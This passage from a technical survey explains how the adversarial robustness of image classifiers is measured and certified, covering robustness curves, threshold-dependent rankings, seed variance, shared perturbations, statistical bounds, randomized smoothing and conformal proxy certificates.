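A smaller severity value is worse, because smaller changes are enough to flip the vulnerable inputs. The original paper's wording can be confusing, since it uses "high severity" for a small value of μ. At ε = 0.05, a severity of 0.049 would mean that almost all of the network's failures need nearly the full permitted change, while a severity of 0.001 would mean that its vulnerable inputs flip after very small changes.

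Severity is hard to interpret without the frequency. Suppose two inputs have radii 5 and 19, with ε = 20. The severity is 12. If further training increases the second radius to 25, that input no longer counts as a failure, and the severity drops to 5, which looks worse even though one radius has grown and none has shrunk. When Bastani and colleagues trained LeNet on their own adversarial examples, the frequency improved from 7.15 to 5.03 percent while the severity fell from 12.4 to 11.7, which may be a similar effect.

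An attack can also overestimate or underestimate severity. It overestimates the radii of the inputs it flips, which raises the average, but inputs whose estimated radius exceeds ε are left out, which can lower it. On the original LeNet, the weaker attack gave a severity of 11.9 and the stronger one 12.4.

Frequency and severity together can distinguish very different networks. A 23-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, had a frequency of 61.5 percent and a severity of 2.82 at the same ε of 20. Most of its images were vulnerable, typically to changes of about one percent of the brightness range. Extra training on adversarial examples reduced the frequency only to 59.6 percent but raised the severity to 3.88, meaning that slightly larger changes were typically needed to alter the network's label for a vulnerable image.

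### Why one threshold can mislead

Suppose that two models classify the same four inputs correctly, with these radii:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Radii | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 3, 3 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 2 | 0% | 50% |
| Mean radius | 1 | 1.6 |
| Smallest radius | 1 | 0.2 |

Model A does better at ε = 0.5, while Model B does better at ε = 2 and has the higher mean. If the expected disturbances never exceed 0.5, Model A is the better choice despite its lower mean.

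Plotting the results for every ε avoids having to choose a threshold. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) defines a robustness curve that gives, for each ε, the share of inputs that the network misclassifies either as they are or after some change of size at most ε. At ε = 0 the curve equals the ordinary error rate. The paper's margin curve compares the changed decision with the original decision instead of the true label, so it starts at zero and shows only how close the inputs lie to the decision boundary. Many papers instead plot robust accuracy, which is one minus the robustness curve's value, against ε.

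The other summaries can be computed from the curve. With accuracy on the vertical axis, the curve's height at ε is the robust accuracy at ε, and the area under it is the mean radius if misclassified inputs count as having radius zero. For the 1,000 evenly spaced inputs, the curve falls from 1 at ε = 0 to 0 at ε = 0.5 in an almost straight line, and the area under it is 0.25. For Model B, the curve stays at 1 up to ε = 0.2 and at one half from there to ε = 3, so the area is 0.2 + 1.4 = 1.6.

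Researchers have often reported much less than the full curve. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single threshold, five for a handful, and five for a wide range. Three of the last five studied randomized smoothing, which produces a radius for each input anyway.

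The ranking of real networks depends on the threshold. Risse and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers that shared an architecture but differed in training. The table gives the l∞ robust error of three of these classifiers (lower is better).

| ε | Training on attacked images | Training on a provable bound on the loss | Training for large l1 and l∞ margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 54% |
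| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 91% |

Training on attacked images gives the best result at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Both thresholds are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 normally use. Testing a few more thresholds does not fully solve the problem. For any two finite sets of thresholds with no value in common, Risse and colleagues construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every threshold in the first set and the other does better at every threshold in the second.

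A curve can also show the effect of training for one threshold. For networks trained to resist l∞ changes of 0.1 on MNIST and FASHION MNIST, the slope of the curve changes at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues suggest that this may be overfitting, since training could move the decision boundary only far enough from the inputs for the network to resist changes of that size.

Someone must still decide which part of the curve matters, but the data limit that choice. The smallest l∞ distance that Risse and colleagues found between two images of different classes was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier must trade accuracy against robustness once ε reaches half this distance, because the midpoint between the two images is then within ε of both and can't have both labels. Risse and colleagues argue that the trade-off starts at the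 full distance. For the closest pair of traffic signs, half the distance is 0.035, or about 9/255, so an ε of 0.3, a common choice for MNIST, would be too large for that data set.

Göpfert and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve. When the boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the curve's shape. In their example, all the points lie at l2 distance 1 from a parabola, so the l2 curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a single threshold. The same points lie at various l1 and l∞ distances from the parabola, so the l1 and l∞ curves rise in several steps.

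### Estimating the whole curve

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, runs AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, at one ε per norm. Repeating this at many values of ε would take a lot of compute. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. The size of the perturbation it finds is an upper bound on that image's radius, and the bounds for all the images give an estimate of the whole curve.

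Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combine several such attacks and keep the smallest distance that any of them finds for each image. They measure computation in passes through the network. Their algorithm starts with an empty combination and repeatedly gives more passes to the attack that improves the estimated curves most per added pass, until it reaches the limit on passes. They chose the combinations on 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images each.

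With a budget of 12,000 passes, the combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack at the standard ε on all 13 test networks in l2, on 10 in l1, and on 5 in l∞. In l∞, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 percentage points on average. AutoAttack therefore remains a good choice for someone who needs only the standard l∞ figure, but minimum-norm attacks also supply the rest of the curve.

Many networks rank differently at different points on the curve. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε in l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places in l∞. To rank networks without choosing ε, they propose the Defense Optimality Index. For each image, they take the largest distance that any network in the comparison achieves. The curve for these distances is the "defense frontier", and a network's index is the area under its own curve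 divided by the area under the frontier.

The index has the same weakness as the mean radius, because it is a ratio of areas and each area is an average distance. If Models A and B above are the only models compared, the best distances for the four inputs are 1, 1, 3 and 3, which average 2. Model A scores 1/2 = 0.5 and Model B scores 1.6/2 = 0.8, even though half of Model B's inputs flip at 0.2. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area does not show where on the curve a network is strong, and advise choosing a network by the part of the curve that matters for the application. The index also depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first in l∞ ranked 16th of 20 in l2.

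They also suggest a way to save computation. If an attack with few passes already puts a new network's curve below the curve that the full attack gave for an established one, a user can reject the new network at once, since more passes can only lower its curve further. This correctly predicts the outcome of the full attack, but it doesn't prove that the new network is less robust, because the established network's curve is only an upper estimate, and a stronger attack might lower it more than the new network's. A proof would need certificates for the established network. The caution applies particularly to networks with masked gradients, because every attack in the collection follows gradients.

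### How radii vary across inputs

Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured radii with a complete verifier instead of attacks. They tested 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks on the first 100 images of the training set and the first 100 of the test set. For each image that a network classified correctly, they searched a grid of 200 values of ε between 0.001 and 0.399 for the largest at which the verifier could prove the decision robust. Time or memory limits widened the gap between the values of ε with a proof and those with a counterexample in only 61 of 2,301 cases. The computation took about three and a half processor hours per image and network, which is a lot for such small networks.

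The ranking of the networks again depended on the threshold. On training images, one network had a robust accuracy of 100 percent at ε = 0.012 and another had 93 percent. At ε = 0.04, the first had 49 percent and the second had 66 percent. The second network had the highest median radius of the twelve networks, although some of its images had very small radii.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the radii follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. A log-normal distribution has a long tail of large values that pulls the mean above the median, so more than half of the inputs have radii below the mean. Bosman and colleagues hope that this pattern will make it possible to assess a network from fewer inputs. The evidence for that is limited, because with at most 100 images per sample, the test could easily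 miss a departure from the log-normal distribution among the smallest radii, which matter most for safety. Also, most of the networks that they trained on adversarial examples did not follow the pattern.

The same paper also examined whether the same images are fragile for every network. On test images, the rank correlation between the radii of two networks averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72 across pairs, where 1 would mean that both networks put the images in the same order. On training images, the average was 0.55. The images that are fragile for one network are therefore only a partial guide to which images are fragile for another.

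An overall figure can also hide differences between classes. If 900 of 1,000 images belong to one class and 100 to another, a certified accuracy of 90 percent can mean 100 percent for the first class and zero for the second. Reporting each class separately avoids this but requires many images. A sample of 100 MNIST digits contains only about ten of each, so one image changes the result for its digit by about ten percentage points. Bosman and colleagues spread 100 test images of traffic signs over more than 40 classes, which leaves two or three per class.

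### How certified robustness varies across training seeds

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a network, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the seed. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4 percent test accuracy, then tried to certify the same 100 test images for all ten, with a limit of five minutes per image.

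At ε = 0.007 in l∞, the share of certified images averaged 54.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.057 points. Networks with nearly the same test accuracy can therefore differ widely in how many images are certified.

The certified share varies so much between seeds partly because Le and Cao measured it where it falls steeply as ε increases. The average share fell from 81.6 percent at ε = 0.006 to 22.3 percent at 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. A seed that increased or reduced every certified radius by 0.001 would therefore change the share at 0.007 by roughly one standard deviation. The difference between seeds is real, but it looks much smaller when measured in radius than in certified share. Some of it may also come from the verifier's time limit.

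Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. The standard deviation across seeds was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five values of ε and 11.8 points at a sixth. They then split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether seeds that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 at every ε on MNIST, as one would expect if a seed shifts all the radii together, but ranged from 0.311 to 0.834 on the Mars images. The best of ten seeds on one set of Mars images may therefore lose much of its advantage on another.

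They compare these spreads with the largest improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness, which range from 2.04 to 9.85 points and are reported without confidence intervals. They conclude that such improvements are likely to be unconvincing. The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the ten networks were trained in the ordinary way, and methods designed for certification may vary less between seeds. For the Mars networks, the spread was also larger than the best published improvements at only one of the six values of ε. But the recommendation to train with several seeds and report the variation is sound for anyone who claims that one training method is better than another.

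The variation between seeds matters less to someone assessing one finished network, because a certificate applies to particular trained weights and stays valid whatever results other seeds give. But if the developer retrains the network, even with the same data and settings, the old certified accuracy is weak evidence about the new network, and someone must run the verifier again.

### One perturbation for all inputs

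Robust accuracy assumes that an adversary can choose a different change for each input. Some disturbances are the same for many inputs. A sticker on a camera lens, for example, affects every picture in much the same way. For a shared perturbation δ, the natural measure is the accuracy under the worst single choice:

SA(ε) = the minimum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of (number of i with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ) / n.

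Suppose the decision boundary is at 0, the inputs are +0.1 and −0.1, the network classifies both correctly, and shifts can be no larger than ε = 0.2. A shift of −0.15 changes the classification of the first input and a shift of +0.15 changes that of the second, so the robust accuracy is 0 percent. But a shift that moves +0.1 below zero also moves −0.1 further down, so no single shift changes both classifications. The accuracy under the worst shared shift is therefore 50 percent.

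The same effect occurs on the larger list of 1,000 evenly spaced inputs. With ε = 0.05, an adversary who perturbs each input separately can flip the predictions for the 50 inputs on each side of the boundary, so the robust accuracy is 90 percent. If the adversary must shift every input by the same amount, it can flip the predictions on only one side, which leaves an accuracy of 95 percent.

Individual certificates still give a valid lower bound on SA(ε). If c of the n inputs are correct and have a certificate at ε, no shared perturbation can flip any of them, so SA(ε) is at least c/n. For the inputs +0.1 and −0.1, this bound is zero. A better verifier for single inputs would not improve it, because each input is vulnerable on its own, and individual certificates do not capture the fact that the two flips need different shifts.

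A relational verifier keeps this information by analysing several runs of the network together, with the same δ in each. Researchers call this task k-UAP verification, where k is the number of inputs and UAP stands for universal adversarial perturbation, meaning one shared by all the inputs. In the two-input example, the correct class leads by 0.1 + δ on the first input and by 0.1 − δ on the second. The leads add up to 0.2 for every δ, so they can't both be negative, and the network classifies at least one input correctly.

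For longer lists, the verifier can use a mixed-integer program. For each input, it computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead that is linear in δ, and adds a yes-or-no variable for whether the input flips. An input can count as flipped only if its lower bound is zero or less. The solver then looks for the δ that allows the most flips. The result is an upper bound on the number of flips, which can be too high because the linear bounds can be loose.

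Even when a verifier uses the same shift δ for every input, it may fail to rule out flips that can't happen together. For example, a network with score s(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.05 classifies the input 0.1 as positive and the input 0 as negative. The first flips only if δ < −0.05 and the second only if δ ≥ 0.05, so no shared shift flips both. For shifts between −0.2 and 0.2, the standard linear upper bound on the ReLU for the second input is 0.5(δ + 0.2). At δ = −0.08, the first input flips, and the bound allows the second ReLU an output of 0.06, which would flip the second input too. The true output is 0, but a verifier that uses only the linear bounds can't rule out two flips.

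Comparing the hidden units of the two runs solves the problem. The value that enters the ReLU is always 0.1 higher in the first run than in the second. Since ReLU is a nondecreasing function, its output in the first run is at least as high as in the second. The output therefore can't be below 0.05 in the first run and at or above 0.05 in the second, so at most one input flips. RACoon, a relational verifier, uses dependencies between runs at every layer by adjusting the linear bounds of several runs jointly. Some earlier relational verifiers linked only the inputs.

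Relational verification becomes harder as the number of runs grows, so a user may need to divide a long list into small batches. If the batches are equally large, the average of their guaranteed accuracies is still a valid lower bound for the whole list, because an adversary that can choose a different δ for each batch is at least as strong as one that must use the same δ throughout. Larger batches can give a tighter bound but require more computation. With one input per batch, the method reduces to individual certificates.

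Training can also use the weaker requirement. Ordinary certified training penalizes a network whenever any perturbation in the ball could flip an input. For +0.1 and −0.1 with ε = 0.2, the two balls overlap, so no classifier can avoid the penalty on both inputs. Cross-input training, the idea behind CITRUS, instead trains the network to classify each input correctly under the perturbations that are harmful to other inputs in the same batch. With a boundary at 0, a shift of −0.15 flips +0.1 but leaves −0.1 correct, and a shift of +0.15 does the opposite. This boundary therefore meets the requirement for these shifts, so training does not have to sacrifice one of the two inputs.

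## From tested inputs to inputs drawn at random

Suppose a verifier certifies 6,200 of 10,000 test images at a chosen ε. That is exactly 62 percent of the test set, but users care about the images the network will receive after the test. If those images and the test images are drawn independently from the same distribution D, the test also gives a lower bound, at a stated confidence level, on the share of images from D at which the network is robust.

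### Bounds on the robust share

Let p be the probability that the verifier certifies a random image from D, and p̂ the certified share among n test images. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart they are likely to be. Write Zᵢ = 1 if the verifier certifies image i and Zᵢ = 0 otherwise. For any s > 0, the event p̂ − p ≥ t is the same as the event that exp(s · Σ(Zᵢ − p)) is at least exp(snt). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Because the images are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, so

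P(p̂ − p ≥ t) ≤ exp(−snt) · ( E[exp(s(Z − p))] )ⁿ.

For any variable between 0 and 1, the expectation on the right is at most exp(s²/8), a fact known as Hoeffding's lemma. The exponent is then −snt + ns²/8, which is smallest at s = 4t:

P(p̂ − p ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

The same argument applies to errors in the other direction, so p̂ misses p by t or more with probability at most 2 · exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is about 0.014 for n = 10,000. So p lies between 0.606 and 0.634 with 95 percent confidence.

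Only the lower end of this interval also bounds the fraction of inputs at which the network is robust, because the network may be robust at inputs that the verifier fails to certify. Someone who needs only the lower limit can use the one-sided bound, t = √(ln 20 / 2n) ≈ 0.012, and conclude that the network is robust at no less than 60.7 percent of the images from D.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of Z, while the Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution of the count k of certified images. Its lower limit is the value of p at which a count of k or more has probability 0.025, and its upper limit is the value at which a count of k or fewer has the same probability. For 6,200 out of 10,000, the interval runs from about 0.610 to 0.630. The improvement over Hoeffding's inequality is larger when p is near 0 or 1. If the verifier certifies all 10,000 images, the one-sided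 Hoeffding limit on the uncertified share is 1.2 percent and the exact limit is 0.03 percent.

Approximations to the binomial are less reliable with few samples. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, criticize a common one, the Agresti-Coull interval, using an example of 2 failures in 30 trials. The interval's lower limit on the failure rate is 0.0153, which they say would wrongly support a claim that the rate is at most 1 percent. But a lower limit above 1 percent is evidence against that claim. The exact lower limit is about 0.012, so both methods lead to the same conclusion here, although the approximate limit is somewhat too high.

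These bounds need no knowledge of the network or of D, but they do depend on how the inputs were chosen:

- The inputs must be held out from training. A network may be more robust on images that it was trained on, so those images are not a fair sample of new ones.
- The draws must be independent. If the 10,000 images are frames from 20 car journeys, only the journeys may be independent. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the 20 certified shares, one for each journey, and the half-width grows to about 0.30.
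- An attacker may change an input by up to ε but must not choose which input to start from. In the running example, whose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and whose decision boundary is at 0.5, the network is robust at 90 percent of inputs for ε = 0.05. An attacker who can choose the starting input can pick 0.499 and succeed every time.

The assessor must also fix ε before looking at the results, unless the verifier returns a certified radius for each image. In that case, a related result, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, gives the same half-width of 0.014 at every ε simultaneously, so the assessor can pick a threshold after seeing the whole robustness curve without weakening the guarantee.

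More precision requires many more samples. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* that Hoeffding's inequality requires a number of samples proportional to 1/t², where t is the half-width. Reducing the half-width from 0.014 to 0.001 would take about 1.8 million images.

### When no input fails

If none of n random inputs fails a test, the 95 percent upper limit q on the failure rate solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n this gives

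q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Cohen and colleagues use the same formula in randomized smoothing: when all n noisy copies of an image receive the same label, their lower bound on that label's probability is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted risk of error.

With 10,000 inputs and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03 percent. A camera system that classifies ten images per second handles 864,000 a day, so at that rate it would fail on about 260 images a day. What counts as a failure depends on the test. If every tested input has a certificate, the limit is on the share of inputs at which the network is not robust. If an attack has failed on every tested input, the limit is only on the share of inputs that this attack can flip.

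A test of this kind can't exclude very rare failures. If a network fails on one input in a million, a sample of 10,000 will contain no failures 99 percent of the time, which is the same result as for a network that never fails. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million inputs without a failure. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, so certifying 3 million at that speed would take over ten years on one graphics card.

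### Multi-level splitting

The same difficulty arises with random perturbations of a single input, where a decision may change so rarely that plain sampling never finds a case. Webb and colleagues' technique for rare failures, mentioned earlier, is adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Let h be the highest rival score minus the score of the predicted class. It is negative while the decision holds and positive once it has changed. With the settings that Li and colleagues chose, the method works as follows:

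1. Draw 200 random perturbations of x and compute h for each.
2. Choose a level that 10 percent of them exceed.
3. Discard the others and replace them with copies of the ones above the level. Move each copy by ten small random steps, rejecting any step that takes h below the level.
4. Choose a new, higher level in the same way, and continue until the level reaches zero.

Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, so ten rounds correspond to a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. Ten rounds take roughly 20,000 passes through the network, whereas plain sampling would need about ten billion passes on average to find one failure.

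Li and colleagues tested this on a classifier for handwritten characters. Their inputs came from a probabilistic program, a model that generates new characters from random pen strokes, so their results describe the program's characters rather than real handwriting. They report the share of characters for which a random perturbation changes the decision with probability at most t. They call the plot of this share against t the cumulative robustness curve.

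In about two hours, plain sampling tested 25 characters with 100,000 perturbations each and found no counterexamples at t = 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻¹⁵. Splitting tested 70 characters in the same time, and an estimated 94.9 percent of characters met the threshold of 10⁻⁵, while only 76.4 percent met 10⁻¹⁵. For about 18 percent of the characters, the failure probability therefore lay between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁵, where 100,000 random perturbations will usually produce no counterexample.

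To cover more characters, Li and colleagues ran splitting on 60 of them and used a regression to predict the failure probabilities of 740 others from the mean and spread of h. This reduced the variation between repeated runs, but the average estimate at t = 10⁻¹⁵ was 73.5 percent, 2.9 points lower than with splitting alone. The difference is about three standard errors over 30 repetitions, so the regression probably introduces a small bias.

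Splitting only partly solves the problem of rare failures. It needs h to rise gradually on the way to a failure. In the running example, with x = 0.2 and perturbations of up to 0.35, h is −1 at every point below 0.49, so no level separates points near the boundary from points far away, and the method can't approach the failures in steps. It can also miss a small isolated pocket of failures if the surrounding scores don't rise toward it. The result is an estimate, not a limit with a stated confidence. Splitting also explores only perturbations of inputs already in the sample, so it won't find a rare, fragile kind of input that the sample doesn't contain.

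### Certificates that can be wrong

Each certificate from randomized smoothing has a risk of α = 0.001 of being false, so a run over 10,000 images may produce ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues therefore call the certified accuracy they report "approximate".

A random image receives a certificate either because the smoothed classifier is robust at that image or because the procedure made an error, which has probability at most α. The robust share of the distribution is therefore at least p − α. Subtracting α, here 0.1 percentage points, lowers the one-sided bound from above from about 60.8 to 60.7 percent.

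Correcting the result for the test set itself requires a limit on the number of false certificates. Cohen and colleagues provide a conversion that holds with high probability over the random noise. Bernstein's inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's but also uses the variance, gives a correction of this kind. With probability at least 1 − ρ,

true certified share ≥ approximate share − α − √( 2α(1 − α) · ln(1/ρ) / n ) − ln(1/ρ) / (3n).

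For n = 10,000 and α = ρ = 0.001, the three terms add up to about 0.0024, so an approximate share of 62 percent becomes at least 61.7 percent. Cohen and colleagues found the difference negligible for small α and left the correction out of their results.

Claiming that every certificate on the list is true requires a stricter setting. To keep the risk of one or more false certificates to at most 5 percent, each of the 10,000 certificates can have a risk of at most 0.000005. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, this lowers the largest radius that the method can certify only from about 3.8σ to 3.7σ.

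### Random inputs with random perturbations

So far the inputs have been random, while the robust share has still required the decision to hold under every perturbation. Some measures make both random. On the running example with ε = 0.05, they give very different values, assuming that the network's labels are correct:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of inputs at which no perturbation flips the label | 90% |
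| Share of inputs at which at most 10% of perturbations flip the label | 92% |
| Share of random perturbations of random inputs that keep the correct label | 97.5% |
| Share of random close pairs whose scores differ by at most 100 times their distance | 100% |

The measure based on random close pairs is the requirement that Mangal and colleagues proposed. With x and x′ drawn independently from D, and δ as the limit on the distance between them, it is

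P( ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ k · ‖x′ − x‖ given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is now a tolerated probability and k the permitted ratio of output change to input change. In the running example, the steepest slope of the score is 100, so every pair satisfies the condition with k = 100. Yet about 2.6 percent of the close pairs lie on opposite sides of the boundary and have different labels.

Because x′ is also a natural input, the measure counts only changes that occur between real inputs. Mangal and colleagues intend it for settings without an attacker. The measure is hard to estimate for photographs because two independently drawn photographs are almost never within a small distance of each other, so a program that draws pairs and keeps the close ones would discard nearly all of them.

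The 2019 paper proposes an algorithm that places two copies of the network side by side, so that a single input to the combined network is a pair (x, x′). The algorithm works backwards from the violated condition to find a set of polyhedra (regions with flat sides) that contains every violating pair. It then draws samples inside these regions and weights them by their probability under D. This is importance sampling, which concentrates samples where failures can occur and uses the weights to correct for that concentration. Unlike multi-level splitting, the backward step can't miss an isolated region of failures, though the sampling inside a large polyhedron still can. The paper doesn't report any experiments with the algorithm.

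gRoMA, a tool by Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), gives a separate figure for each output class. It draws inputs of one class, applies RoMA (the earlier method that fits a normal distribution to scores) to estimate how often random perturbations of each input cause a misclassification, and combines the results with a bound on the sampling error. On CIFAR-10, they found large gaps between classes, which a single average over all inputs would have hidden. The tool shares RoMA's dependence on how well the normal distribution fits in the tail.

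Mu and Lim define tower robustness as the probability that the network correctly labels a random perturbation of a random input. They propose it as an alternative to definitions that stack one tolerance on another. Requiring every perturbation to keep the label is often too strict, so these definitions permit a share κ of harmful perturbations. The actual share is unknown, so a test on random samples determines whether an input meets the limit, and the test may err with probability α. Results differ between inputs, so the final figure is the share of inputs that pass.

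A full claim might then be that, with 95 percent confidence, at least 90 percent of inputs pass a test. In this example, an input is bad if more than 1 percent of its perturbations are harmful, and the test accepts a bad input at most 5 percent of the time. Mu and Lim object that such claims are about "the probability that the probability" of something is small. They also point out that a developer can improve the score by choosing larger κ and α.

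The tower law of probability removes the layers, because averaging the failure probability at each input over the inputs gives the overall failure probability. Mu and Lim illustrate the law with a carnival game. A player gets machine A with probability 0.4 and machine B with probability 0.6. The average payout is 5 dollars on A and 4 on B, so the overall average is 0.4 · 5 + 0.6 · 4 = 4.40 dollars.

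To connect tower robustness with existing tests, they let q be the probability that a random input passes the stacked test and prove that

tower robustness > (1 − κ) · (q − α) / (1 + α).

With the default κ = α = 0.1, this bound is at most 0.74, even if every input passes. With κ = α = 0.01, it can reach 0.97. Larger tolerances therefore no longer make the network look more robust. But tower robustness is a single probability, so an assessor can estimate it directly, without κ or a separate test at each input, by drawing one perturbation for each of 10,000 random inputs and counting the correct labels. If 9,750 are correct, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.972 to 0.978.

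The average does not show how failures are distributed across inputs. Suppose that in one network, 1 percent of the perturbations of every input are harmful. In another, all perturbations of 1 percent of the inputs are harmful, and the other inputs have no harmful perturbations. Both networks have a tower robustness of 99 percent, but an attacker can change the first network's prediction on every input and the second's on only 1 percent of inputs.

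Mu and Lim show that tower robustness equals ordinary accuracy on a version of D blurred by the random perturbations. It is a useful measure for sensor noise, but a high value is weak evidence of robustness to attacks. On CIFAR-10, with l∞ changes of up to 8/255, their best network had a tower robustness of at least 90.6 percent. At the same radius, the attacks of Risse and colleagues caused errors on 73 to 92 percent of images for the three networks in the earlier table. The networks differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Mu and Lim argue that worst-case scores are so low that they give little practical confidence, but if the system faces attackers, a low score correctly indicates the risk.

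### Conformal risk control

A system may need to decide whether to trust each prediction as it arrives, without time to compute a full certificate. Conformal risk control, introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2022, sets the threshold for these decisions so that the average error rate stays below a chosen α.

Let L(x, λ) be the loss on input x when the system uses threshold λ. The loss must lie between 0 and some maximum l, and must never increase as λ becomes stricter. The method takes n calibration inputs, computes their average loss L̄ₙ(λ), and chooses the smallest λ that satisfies

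(n / (n + 1)) · L̄ₙ(λ) + l / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The left side is the average loss over n + 1 inputs if the next input has the worst possible loss. The actual loss can't be worse, so the chosen threshold is at least as strict as the one that would keep the true average over all n + 1 inputs at or below α. The inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, so the new input is no more likely than any other to have a high loss. Its expected loss is therefore at most α. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the method does not require independence.

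For example, suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, with n = 500 and α = 0.05. The rule then permits at most 24 errors among the calibration inputs, because 25/501 is just below 0.05 and 26/501 is above it.

### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use conformal risk control to avoid most of the computation in randomized smoothing. Their proxy, a faster test, adds noise to the input once, runs the network, and passes the input if the score of the predicted class exceeds λ. During calibration, they also run the full smoothing certificate on each input. An error is an input that passes the proxy but fails the certificate. The calibration inputs need no labels because only the results of the two tests are compared.

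Ordinary risk control would limit these errors for unaltered inputs. An attacker, however, can move an input by up to r in l2 in order to win approval. The random noise limits how much this helps. If the proxy approves the noisy version of an input with probability a, an attack can raise that probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + r/σ), by the same argument that gives the smoothing radius. As a function of a, this expression is concave: its graph bends downwards. The average of a concave function is never larger than the function of the average (Jensen's inequality), so it is enough to calibrate the average error on unaltered inputs to the stricter level

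α′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ ).

For α = 0.05, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, this level is about 2.7 percent. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 network, Zargarbashi and colleagues obtained these results:

| Method | Share certified or approved | Approved without a smoothing certificate | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.06% | none | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 2.29% | 51 |
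| Proxy first, smoothing if it rejects | 72.35% | 2.29% | 829 |

The proxy needs only one forward pass, and the other 50 determine the label by majority vote. Using the proxy alone therefore takes about 1/39 of the computation that smoothing does, but it approves fewer images. The combined method scores 2.29 points higher than smoothing only because it counts images that the proxy approves and smoothing does not certify. Some of those images may be robust anyway.

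The share of images that were both classified correctly and approved was 48.5 percent for the proxy alone and 56.1 percent for smoothing. The best single-pass verifier in the comparison certified 41.2 percent at about the same radius. Because that verifier gives a guarantee for each image and uses a different architecture, the figures show what users can gain by accepting a weaker guarantee, but they are not a basis for ranking the methods.

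The share of images the proxy approves drops quickly as the radius increases. At r = 0.5 it approved 29 percent, compared with 55 percent for smoothing, because the corrected level α′ drops to 0.4 percent. At r = 0.75, α′ is about 0.08 percent. Even with no errors in the calibration set, the left side of the threshold formula is 1/(n + 1), so the proxy can't approve anything unless n is at least about 1,200. Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500 calibration inputs and report no results for the basic proxy at this radius. A variant that takes many noise samples during calibration approved 38.9 percent of the images at this radius with a vision transformer.

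### What a marginal guarantee leaves out

A smoothing certificate applies to the user's specific image, with a 0.1 percent risk of error. The proxy's guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over random inputs. It limits the share of all inputs that the proxy approves after an attack has changed the prediction.

The probability that an approved image was wrongly approved can exceed α. If the proxy approves 56 percent of all inputs and wrongly approves 5 percent of all inputs, then about 9 percent of its approvals are wrong. In the ImageNet experiment, approved images without a certificate made up 2.29 percent of all images and about 4 percent of the approved ones.

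Errors can also be concentrated in particular classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and if they are equally common, the proxy could wrongly approve every image from 50 of them and still have an average error of 5 percent. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the risk can exceed α in rare classes and in parts of the input space. They suggest using the proxy where some errors are acceptable, such as for monitoring robustness over a large dataset or deciding when to run the computationally intensive certificate.

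The average also covers possible calibration sets, so the threshold from a particular set can have a somewhat higher risk. On the vision transformer at r = 0, for example, the measured rate was 5.79 percent. The smoothing certificates used in calibration may be false, and allowing for this raises the limit from 5 to 5.1 percent.

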